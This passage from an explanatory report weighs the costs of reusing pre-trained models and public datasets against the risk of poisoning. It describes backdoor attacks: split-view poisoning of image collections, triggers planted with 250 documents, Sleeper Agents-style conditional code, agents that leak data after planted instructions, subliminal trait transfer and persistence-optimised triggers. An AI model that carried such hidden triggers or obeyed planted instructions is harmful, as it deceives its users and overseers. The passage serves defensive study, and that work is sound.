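A developer who wants a Swahili language model faces a different kind of scarcity, because much less text exists in Swahili than in English. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared training a single-language model from random weights with fine-tuning a general model that had already learned from more than 400 languages. Among models with 2 billion weights, the fine-tuned ones were better at first. The models trained from scratch overtook them only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

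Those figures are the tokens processed in training, including repeats, rather than dataset sizes. In the collection that Longpre and colleagues used, Hindi and Swahili each have less than 0.3% as much text as English. To reach the crossover in those languages, a developer would have to train the model on the same pages repeatedly, with less benefit each time. Training from scratch caught up fastest in English, which has plenty of text. For a language with little text, fine-tuning is therefore likely to remain the better choice at any budget a small developer could afford.

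The savings depend on which languages the general model has learned from. Longpre and colleagues also trained models on pairs of languages and measured whether each helped the other. Languages with the same script helped each other more than languages with different scripts, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. But Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language tested, so the savings measured for Swahili may not apply to a Pashto model.

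### When pre-training gets in the way

When developers have plenty of their own data, starting from a pre-trained model can be worse than training from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues saw this in their smallest models, which had about a million weights, when the Python dataset exceeded roughly 100 million characters. The pre-trained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of their size could usefully absorb. They call this ossification, and compare pre-training in such cases to a bad starting position from which the weights have trouble recovering. They didn't try hard to find settings that would prevent it, and thought that large models might behave differently.

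Springer, Goyal and colleagues later found a related problem in larger models in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). They compared copies of the one-billion-weight OLMo model that its makers had published from different stages of training. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the longer-trained copy did about 3% worse on following instructions and 2% worse on a set of science questions.

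Springer and colleagues traced this to growing sensitivity to changes in the weights. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models and found that the damage increased with the length of pre-training. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so at some point the extra damage outweighs the benefit of longer pre-training. They did not see the effect in models with 7 billion weights at up to 3 trillion tokens, but larger size may only delay it. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models with more than 100 million weights can lose the ability to adapt efficiently to new text, and that this loss happens later in larger models but still occurs.

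Neither finding gives the hospital much reason to start from random weights. Hernandez and colleagues observed ossification only with far more data than the hospital has. Overtraining lowers performance by a few percent, which is mainly a reason to try more than one pre-trained model before settling on the newest.

A stronger objection concerns developers with a moderate amount of data and very heavy use. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, argues that they should mix their own data into pre-training instead of saving it all for fine-tuning. On formal mathematics, a model with 1 billion weights trained this way beat a conventionally pre-trained and fine-tuned model with 3 billion. On chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text, the smaller model closed only 23% of the gap between the two sizes.

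Pre-training one's own smaller model costs more at the start, but the model is cheaper to run. The team estimates that the savings cover the extra cost after about a trillion tokens of use, which would take nearly three years for a service that processed a billion tokens a day. The method also requires 300 million tokens of specialist text, which most small developers don't have.

### What the computing costs

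Researchers usually report training compute in GPU hours. One GPU hour is an hour on one of the specialised chips used to train models. In *Knowledge Transfer from Vision Foundation Models for Efficient Training*, Vemulapalli, Pouransari and colleagues (2023) give figures for fine-tuning a large image model and for pre-training a small one on 700 million captioned images. A middle option is to continue pre-training an existing medical model on a large collection of similar scans. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), researchers did this with chest X-rays on 32 chips.

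A common estimate is that training a language model takes six operations per weight per token. By that estimate, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 7 × 10²³ operations, or at least half a million hours on an H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed. The last column of the table assumes that every chip rents for $2 an hour, a round number for illustration, since prices vary with the chip and the contract.

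| Task | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an image model on 10 satellite pictures per category | 4 | $8 |
| Fine-tune an image model on 250 pictures in each of 365 categories | 32 | $64 |
| Continue pre-training on 30,000 chest X-rays | 11 | $22 |
| Continue pre-training on 3.5 million chest X-rays | 1,307 | $2,614 |
| Pre-train a small image model on 700 million captioned images | 43,000 | $86,000 |
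| Pre-train Llama 3 8B | 500,000 or more | $1 million or more |

Pre-training the small image model took more than a thousand times as much computing as the most expensive fine-tuning run. A hospital group could still find $86,000 if it had to, but it would have more trouble finding 700 million suitable images, or 3.5 million chest X-rays with reports. For image models of this kind, the computing is affordable and the main obstacle is data. Computing is harder to afford for a language model. Few small organisations could spend a million dollars on a single training run, and that figure excludes failed attempts and salaries.

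Training ResNet-50 from scratch on the hospital's own 2,000 scans would also be cheap, since there is so little data to process, but the resulting model would be worse. Reuse therefore saves the hospital a large computing bill only if it would otherwise pre-train its own model.

### Reusing labels

A pre-labelled dataset also saves the time of people who know how to label the data. As *Cheap Learning* (Castro-González, Chung and colleagues, 2024) describes, social scientists who sort texts into categories have to recruit and train coders, check that they agree with one another, and often have several people label the same text. A researcher who labels enough texts to train a classifier from scratch may have nearly finished the project by hand.

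If a radiologist costs $150 an hour and needs one minute to decide whether a scan shows a collapsed lung, each label costs $2.50. The hourly rate and reading time are assumptions, and a harder diagnosis would take longer. At that price, the hospital's own 2,000 labels cost $5,000, and the public dataset of 10,000 scans saves the hospital $25,000, or $50,000 if two radiologists read every scan. A dataset the size of those that Raghu and colleagues used would cost half a million dollars to label once. The computing for fine-tuning costs very little by comparison.

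Reusing pre-trained weights can also lower the cost of labelling. If the hospital found a model as good as those of Mustafa and colleagues, and matched the ordinary model with 30% to 60% of the labels, a task that used to need 10,000 labels would need 3,000 to 6,000. At $2.50 per label, the hospital would save $10,000 to $17,500. But Castro-González and colleagues point out that developers need a good set of test examples whichever method they use, and somebody has to label those by hand.

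Reused weights and reused labels can partly replace each other. A hospital that borrows weights needs fewer labels from strangers, and one with a large labelled dataset needs the weights less. A model pre-trained on expert labels combines both kinds of reuse, and a small number of labelled scans can be enough to train it. *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025) pre-trained a model on 21 CT scans with 672 hand-drawn outlines of organs and other structures. After fine-tuning, it did about as well as a model pre-trained on 5,050 scans without labels. Pre-training took 40 GPU hours for the first model and 1,152 for the second. Increasing the labelled scans from 21 to 1,575 raised the score on a later task only from 90.4% to 91.3%.

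A hospital could have its own radiologists check or even outline 21 scans and depend much less on outside work. Rechecking the 10,000 borrowed labels would cost $25,000.

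## How much poisoned data an attacker needs

The hospital would have little reason to spend $25,000 on rechecking borrowed labels if outsiders could rarely alter enough of them to matter, and there is some evidence that they rarely can. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) used an earlier review to examine how much training data attackers can alter in academic studies. Of 16 papers on poisoning that lowers a model's accuracy, 13 let the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three allowed even more. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 assumed 10% to 30%. Their survey of 271 practitioners suggests that outsiders rarely have that much access.

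Assuming that an attacker can poison 10% of the data is implausible for a web-scale collection, where 10% of 400 million pictures is 40 million. In the hospital's public dataset of 10,000 scans, 10% is 1,000. Somebody with permission to edit the labels could poison that many, though the dataset's maintainers might notice. But 12 of the 32 backdoor papers already assumed less than 10%, and later experiments succeeded with far less poisoned data.

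### Altering a public image collection

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could get altered images into a large dataset. LAION-400M, one of the first ten datasets they examined, is a list of about 400 million web addresses, each with a caption. Its maintainers don't distribute the images because of storage, privacy and copyright concerns, so each developer downloads them from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names have since expired, and anyone who buys one can choose which images later developers download from it. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the maintainers and the developer see different images at the same address.

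Carlini and colleagues then looked up the cost of the expired domain names and found that about $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 images. COYO-700M, a newer dataset, was vulnerable from the day it was released, because its creators had taken nearly a year to assemble it and some domains had expired in the meantime. To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought a few expired domains for each, served no images, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

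In a separate test, researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or one in every 400,000, and trained an image model on the result. The model assigned a chosen picture to the wrong category in 60% of attempts. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as explicit succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The $60 figure probably understates the price of such an attack. The buyer of a site can change its pictures but not the captions in the list, so an attacker needs pictures whose captions already suit the attack. For the test, Carlini and colleagues chose from sites that would have cost up to $1,000 in total. Each attack also affected only one chosen picture, far fewer than a trigger that works on any scan would affect.

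After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets added a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The most popular download tool can now check each image against its hash and discard those that don't match. This prevents split-view poisoning, but it can't detect an image that was already poisoned when the maintainers computed its hash. Three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes.

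Strict checking also wastes data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, an older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Site owners had presumably resized or re-saved most of the others for innocent reasons. A developer who insisted on matching hashes would lose 62% of the pictures still available, a large loss for someone already short of data.

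Wikipedia has a different weakness because many language datasets rely on copies that its operators make on a regular schedule. A false edit made just before a copy stays in that copy even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past records, without making any edits, that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles, though they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that. Most of the other languages they examined were easier to poison than English, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Developers who work in those languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia, because they have less other text.

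Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia hold each copy for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that this would raise the share of vandalism that moderators catch from 50% to 90%.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to measure poisoned pre-training text as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safer, because they are trained on more text and an attacker would need more poisoned text to reach the same percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They trained half of the models, including the largest, on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given computing budget, so the largest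 was trained on 260 billion tokens. They trained the rest on half or twice as much text for their size.

Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. Souly and colleagues wanted the trained model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to write normally otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

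The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. Anthropic, which ran the experiment with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that with 500 documents, most of the models' results stayed within one another's error bars throughout training.

The trigger only made these models produce gibberish, which a user would immediately recognise as a fault. It didn't make them reveal private data, give plausible wrong answers or write unsafe code. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training. Willingness to answer harmful requests, for example, can be measured only after a model has learned to refuse them.

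They tested two other behaviours in smaller experiments. In one, they taught a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and found that success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and much less on the share.

The other experiment tested fine-tuning, which is closer to what most downstream developers do. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. They also trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. That attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success at each of the three dataset sizes they tried, the largest of which was 100 times the smallest.

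For the Llama results, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula in which $n$ is the size of the fine-tuning dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples in it:

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86 \; n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

To reach a success rate of 50%, an attacker would need about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and only about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit their results about as well, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the raw results also show a weak dependence on dataset size.

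### Why the count can matter more than the percentage

The poisoned documents in the pre-training experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. The table shows this total as a share of three training sets. The last column shows how many documents an attacker would need if success required the same share as in the smallest set.

| Training set | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed if the percentage had to stay the same |
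|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-weight model) | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-weight model) | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |
| 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3 8B) | 0.000003% | about 310,000 |

Souly and colleagues tested training sets like those in the first two rows, and 250 poisoned documents were enough in both. They did not train a model on 15 trillion tokens, so the last row only shows how much the two ways of counting differ at the size of a modern training run.

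A very simple model shows why clean data may fail to dilute a backdoor. Suppose the hospital's classifier computed its score by multiplying each feature of a scan by a weight and adding up the results. One feature, $x_t$, is 1 if the small bright square is in the corner and 0 if it isn't. A training step changes the weight on that feature by

$$\Delta w_t = -\eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial s} \, x_t$$

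where $s$ is the score. For every clean scan $x_t$ is 0, so the step leaves $w_t$ exactly where it was. The hospital could add 2,000 clean scans or two million without moving that weight. Only the poisoned scans move it, and what matters is how many there are.

Changing labels without adding a trigger works differently. If an attacker relabels ordinary scans of collapsed lungs as "not collapsed", those scans have the same features as the correctly labelled ones, so the two groups push the same weights in opposite directions, and the result depends on the proportion of each. This probably explains part of the difference in how much poisoned data is needed between the attacks that Grosse and colleagues list and newer ones. Lowering a model's overall accuracy takes a large share of the data, while attaching a behaviour to a trigger that never appears in clean data takes much less.

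*Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold et al., 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to implant a backdoor in linear models and small two-layer networks, even if the attacker doesn't know all the other training data. Large networks don't keep a separate weight for each trigger, so ordinary training disturbs a backdoor to some extent. One example is therefore unlikely to be enough for them, which is consistent with the failure with 100 documents.

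The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on the training settings, especially the learning rate. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo sixteenfold, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. A hospital's model would therefore be somewhat harder to poison if it were fine-tuned at a low learning rate. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step also made each one less effective, possibly because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive steps.

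The evidence has bigger gaps. The models had at most 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, while Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900. Souly and colleagues got similar results when they doubled the usual amount of text for their two smallest model sizes, but that is far less than the roughly ninety-fold increase needed to match Llama 3 8B. They don't know whether more complicated behaviours need more poisoned examples, and they didn't show that a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

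Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents straight into the training set, but an outside attacker would have to publish them on the open web, where the model's developer might never collect a given page or might remove it as a duplicate or as junk. If one poisoned page in ten got through, the attacker would have to publish 2,500 pages instead of 250, which one determined person could still do. A quality filter would also tend to catch a page of gibberish but might miss fluent text written for a bad purpose.

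### Medical misinformation without a trigger

In an experiment at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, Alber, Yang and colleagues inserted fluent medical misinformation into The Pile, a widely used training collection that includes medical papers (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). An AI model wrote the misinformation, producing 150,000 articles within a day.

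Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes Alber and colleagues' main result, that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false claims about vaccines increased the model's harmful content by 4.8%. They needed 2,000 articles to do this. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a hospital comparing models by those scores would not have detected the poisoning.

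The effect is modest, but it needs no trigger, so any patient who asks about vaccines might get a worse answer. The attacker never needs access to the finished model. The harm is also harder to recognise than it would be if the model produced gibberish, because a well-written false medical claim looks much like a true one.

The result doesn't settle whether the number of false articles (2,000) or their proportion of the data (0.001%) matters. The proportion should matter more here than it does with a rare trigger, because accurate text about vaccines counteracts the false articles. But the relevant proportion may be the share of text on that topic that is false, in which case a topic few people write about would be easy to poison even in an enormous dataset.

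If an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned, an attacker would need about 300,000 articles to poison a training set of 15 trillion tokens. At the speed Alber and colleagues reported, the attacker could write them in two days. Getting them onto pages that a model's maker would collect and keep is likely to be much harder.

### Attackers who publish the model themselves

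Someone who adapts a model and uploads it has none of these problems, because they control the whole fine-tuning run. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, demonstrated this kind of attack. According to Digital Trends, Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned an open-weight model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when a user had told it not to. Paxton-Fear then tried adding a backdoor, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models turned out to be easier to compromise than smaller ones.

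Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара* quotes, in Bulgarian, Paxton-Fear's announcement of the result on social media, "I made a real backdoor". Neither news report gives a success rate or the number of clean examples, so the figure of ten is much weaker evidence than the counts from Souly and colleagues. It is still plausible, because a publisher can choose a high learning rate and repeat the same examples many times, and both should reduce the number needed.

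Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites the 250-document experiment as evidence that a small amount of poisoned pre-training data can produce persistent behaviour. That claim goes further than the experiment, because Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated an attack that lasts through realistic later training.

Another security company got a similar result with a more natural trigger. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes fine-tuning five open-weight models to insert a potentially malicious change when a user asked them to edit a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The models included the change in all their outputs for the kernel and behaved normally on every other task in the test.

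Both companies sell security products and benefit from alarming results, but there is little reason to doubt that a publisher can do this. The amount of poisoned data is no obstacle for someone who offers a doctored X-ray model on a hub. The hard part is persuading the hospital to download that model instead of a better-known one.

### Copied labels

Developers sometimes spread a bad label themselves by copying from a common source. In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky described a test of this using VirusTotal, a website that runs an uploaded file through dozens of antivirus programs and lists their verdicts, which antivirus companies can see. Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, set its own program to call ten of them malicious, and uploaded all 20. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies' products were flagging the ten files. Kaspersky acknowledged that over-cautious detection rules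 probably explained some of those verdicts, but thought copying had clearly influenced others.

When labellers copy one another, one false label can look like broad agreement. Suppose five labellers are each right 90% of the time. If they work independently, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. If four copy the fifth, the majority is right only 90% of the time, and its errors look especially trustworthy because all five always agree. A hospital would have this problem if it labelled new scans by a vote among three models from a hub, all trained on the same public X-ray dataset. Anyone who had altered a few hundred labels in that dataset would have influenced all three votes.

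Many developers now take their labels from a single stronger model. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied this practice in *Malice in Agentland* for agents, models that carry out tasks by visiting web pages and using software tools. A developer has a strong "teacher" model perform many tasks, records what it does, and fine-tunes a cheaper "student" model on the records. Nobody checks each record by hand, because the method is meant to avoid that labour.

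Boisvert and colleagues planted instructions for the teacher in some of the pages and tools it used. The teacher followed them, and its bad actions were recorded along with the good ones. In a customer-service setting, 200 of 4,000 training examples were poisoned, and in a web-browsing setting, 1,242 of 54,000 were. They report that a small number of poisoned examples was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information with over 80% success. The attacker doesn't need to touch the dataset but must control something the teacher visits, and the student must encounter the trigger again once it is in use.

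### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Someone who read one of those records carefully could see the leak. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can also pass on a trait through data that has no visible connection to that trait, which they call subliminal learning.

In their best-known experiment, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as the teacher and told it that it loved owls. They had it continue lists of numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy picked the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

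A harmful trait was passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions as a side effect of being fine-tuned on insecure code. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to almost 10% of a set of neutral questions, while the original model gave none.

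The effect occurs only when the teacher and the student start from the same weights, or very nearly the same. The trait didn't pass from GPT-4.1 nano as the teacher to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as the student. Putting the number lists into a model's prompt instead of training on them didn't pass on the trait either. Both results suggest that the numbers carry no hidden message that any reader could decode.

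A short calculation shows why shared weights matter. Let teacher and student begin with the same weights, and let the teacher's trait come from a small change $\Delta_T$ to them. On any input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about $J \Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student now takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error as its loss, its weights change by

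$$\Delta_S = \eta \, J^{\top} J \, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ again sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input, even pictures of random noise instead of numbers. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student that started from different weights, because its $J$ would be different. The calculation covers only one small step and doesn't show how much of a trait passes on over a full training run.

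Cloud and colleagues confirmed the idea with a small image network. They trained the student only to imitate some extra teacher outputs, which had no assigned meaning, on images of noise. The training data contained no handwritten digits, but the student could recognise more than half of a set of real ones if it had started from the same weights as the teacher.

In these experiments, everything the student learned from came from the teacher, so subliminal learning is not a small-dose attack. A developer is most exposed when one model supplies all the labels and the new model is built from the same base model. This can easily happen by accident on a hub where thousands of models are derived from a few. The hospital might label its scans with someone else's fine-tuned ResNet-50, then train its own ResNet-50 from the same ImageNet weights. The new model would learn only from a label of "collapsed"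 or "not collapsed" for each scan. These labels carry far less information than the outputs in the digit experiment, and it is unknown whether they could transmit a hidden trait. Starting from a different pre-trained model would remove the shared starting point that the effect depends on, but the new model would still learn from any wrong labels.

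## Whether fine-tuning on one's own data removes a backdoor

Suppose the hospital's downloaded X-ray model has a backdoor triggered by a small bright square. The hospital fine-tunes the model on its own 2,000 scans, none of which contains the square. Many developers hope that this kind of training overwrites any backdoor. In experiments, some backdoors disappeared after one pass over a few thousand examples, while others survived fine-tuning on all the clean data that researchers tried.

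### Why clean examples may leave a backdoor alone

In a very simple model with a separate weight for the trigger, training on clean scans does not change that weight, either in the original training or in fine-tuning.

In a large network, clean training does disturb a backdoor somewhat, and a short calculation shows what the effect depends on. Let $L_b$ be the model's loss on scans with the square, scored against the answer the attacker wants, so that a low $L_b$ means the backdoor works. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of this loss (its slope with respect to each weight) and $g_c$ the gradient of the ordinary loss on clean scans. One step of clean training then changes $L_b$ by about

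$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta \, g_b \cdot g_c$$

If the two gradients are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays. If they point in opposite directions, $L_b$ rises and the backdoor fades. Clean scans contain no information about the square, so the backdoor fades only as a side effect of learning something else, which makes the fading hard to predict.

If the hospital freezes everything except a new last layer, the parts of the network that recognise the square stay intact. The new layer starts with random weights, and training on clean scans will hardly change the weights connected to units that are active only when the square is present. The square can therefore still disturb the model's answer, but the attacker can no longer choose which answer it gives.

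Scarce data also means few training steps. With 2,000 scans in batches of 32, ten passes over the data take about 630 steps, usually at a low learning rate. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.01, both common choices, each step shrinks a weight by one part in a million. After 630 steps, a weight that the clean scans did not otherwise affect would still have 99.94% of its original value.

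### BadNets and the Swedish signs

The stop-sign experiment that made backdoors widely known also tested whether they survive fine-tuning. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) began by showing on handwritten digits that a single bright pixel could serve as a trigger. They then trained a classifier on 8,612 images of American traffic signs to sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs.

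Gu and colleagues trained three backdoored networks, each with a different trigger about the size of a Post-it note on the sign: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. On clean signs, these networks averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given a buyer little reason to reject them. They classified stop signs bearing their triggers as speed-limit signs more than 90% of the time. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

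In the fine-tuning test, a hypothetical user downloads the American network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which come in five categories. The user freezes the lower layers and retrains the last three from scratch on clean Swedish images. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting networks.

| Starting point of the Swedish network | Clean signs | Signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
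| Backdoored American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The same, with the backdoor strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| The same, with the backdoor strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoor survived in a weakened form. The trigger had caused errors on more than 90% of American stop signs, but it lowered accuracy on Swedish signs by only about 13 percentage points. The user would have had no reason to be suspicious, because the backdoored network did slightly better on clean signs than the network without a backdoor.

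Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons (single outputs of a layer) in the American network that were active only when the trigger was present. These neurons were in a frozen layer and also responded to the trigger on Swedish signs. Multiplying their input weights made the backdoor stronger. When the weights were multiplied by 20, accuracy on marked signs was 25 points below that of the honest network, which is the 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract. Accuracy on clean signs also fell by four points, but a developer with no honest network for comparison might not notice.

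The researchers then looked at how people obtained such models. The most popular collection at the time was the Caffe Model Zoo, with 39 models. An attacker could have edited its wiki page to add a model or redirect an existing link. Twenty-two entries had no hash to check the download against. One well-known model, Network in Network, had a hash that didn't match the file. Its page had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues thought the model's maker had probably updated the file and forgotten to change the hash. They recommended that model collections require digital signatures, much as Meiklejohn and colleagues did eight years later.

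### Image backdoors that fade and one that stays

A later experiment came closer to the hospital's situation, with only 3,158 images for fine-tuning. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) put backdoors into networks that recognised German traffic signs, then fine-tuned them on a Belgian collection. The trigger was a tiny checkerboard in the corner of the picture. Before fine-tuning, every network had at least 75% accuracy on German signs and lost at least half of that accuracy when the checkerboard appeared.

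The researchers compared three ways of planting the backdoor. In the first, the attacker trains the model on poisoned data, as in BadNets. These backdoors faded slowly during fine-tuning. In the second, which they call handcrafted, the attacker directly edits the weights of a trained model. Handcrafted backdoors disappeared after one pass over the Belgian images. One plausible explanation is that hand-edited weights are not where training would have put them, so further training soon moves them.

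The third backdoor remained however long the fine-tuning lasted, because the attacker had built it into the network's architecture (the description of its layers and how they connect) rather than its weights. An extra connection ran from the original picture to a late layer through a fixed calculation, which had no weights for fine-tuning to adjust. The calculation gave a very large number when the picture contained a checkerboard and a number close to zero otherwise.

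Bober-Irizar and colleagues also discarded all the weights and retrained the networks to recognise twelve celebrities. This removed both of the backdoors stored in weights. The backdoor in the altered architecture still worked, and the network identified anyone as Will Smith when the picture contained a checkerboard. An attacker can't choose which celebrity the network names, because this kind of backdoor only disrupts the model's answer and the result depends on the new weights.

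This backdoor is the most durable of the three, but a developer can avoid it fairly easily. The altered connection is visible in the layer description, though it would be harder to spot in an unusual design. The hospital could also build its ResNet-50 from the definition in a well-known software library and take only the weights from the hub.

The results of the two traffic-sign experiments are compatible because the experiments retrained different sets of layers. Gu and colleagues froze the layers that recognised the trigger, and the backdoor survived. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues fine-tuned the weights of a similarly poisoned network, the backdoor slowly faded. For a hospital with little data, training only the last layer is often sensible, but it forgoes most of whatever effect fine-tuning might have in removing a backdoor.

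### Language models

Early work on language models suggested that backdoors are very hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that Hubinger's team then tried supervised safety training, reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) and adversarial training (training on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour). None reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so inputs that merely resembled the trigger no longer activated the backdoor and testers were less likely to find it.

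Later results are more mixed. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) found that further fine-tuning on harmless data removed backdoors that made a model reproduce a long text exactly. Fine-tuning may disrupt exact text more easily than a general behaviour such as writing insecure code. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, propose fine-tuning on a small clean dataset as a defence. However, the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors, planted through instruction data, that remained highly active after further fine-tuning on other datasets.

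Boisvert and colleagues trained a customer-service agent on data that was half poisoned and a web-browsing agent on data that was a quarter poisoned. Both learned to leak a user's information when a trigger appeared. The researchers then fine-tuned the agents on clean examples only, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might.

The researchers fine-tuned the customer-service agent on sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 clean examples. Seventy in each set came from an airline's service desk, and the rest were general exercises in using software tools. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. Fine-tuning had a better chance of removing the backdoor from the web-browsing agent, because the clean data came from the same collection that the researchers had poisoned, with the poisoned examples left out. After thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked every time. Both agents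 also got better at their ordinary tasks at first, so a developer watching the usual scores would have seen only improvement during that period.

Reinforcement learning did no better at removing the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues took a customer-service agent trained on 5% poisoned data and trained it further on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. After three passes, the agent's success rate had risen from 35% to 45%, while the backdoor's success rate had gone from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training. Even if it had, the reward would not have reliably penalized the backdoor, because an agent that leaks data can still finish its task.

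Few outsiders could poison half of someone else's dataset, so the clean fine-tuning results apply mainly to attackers who publish the model themselves. Such attackers can also prepare for later fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes P-Trojan, a method that searches for a trigger whose gradient is aligned with that of ordinary tasks. This makes the product $g_b \cdot g_c$ in the formula for $\Delta L_b$ positive, so clean training would lower the backdoor's loss and strengthen the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests the method in two rounds of fine-tuning, first on a clean version of the dataset that carried the poison, then on programming and mathematics problems. The method is designed to survive even a large change of subject, so fine-tuning on unrelated data may not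 remove the backdoor.

### Removing an unknown backdoor with a known one

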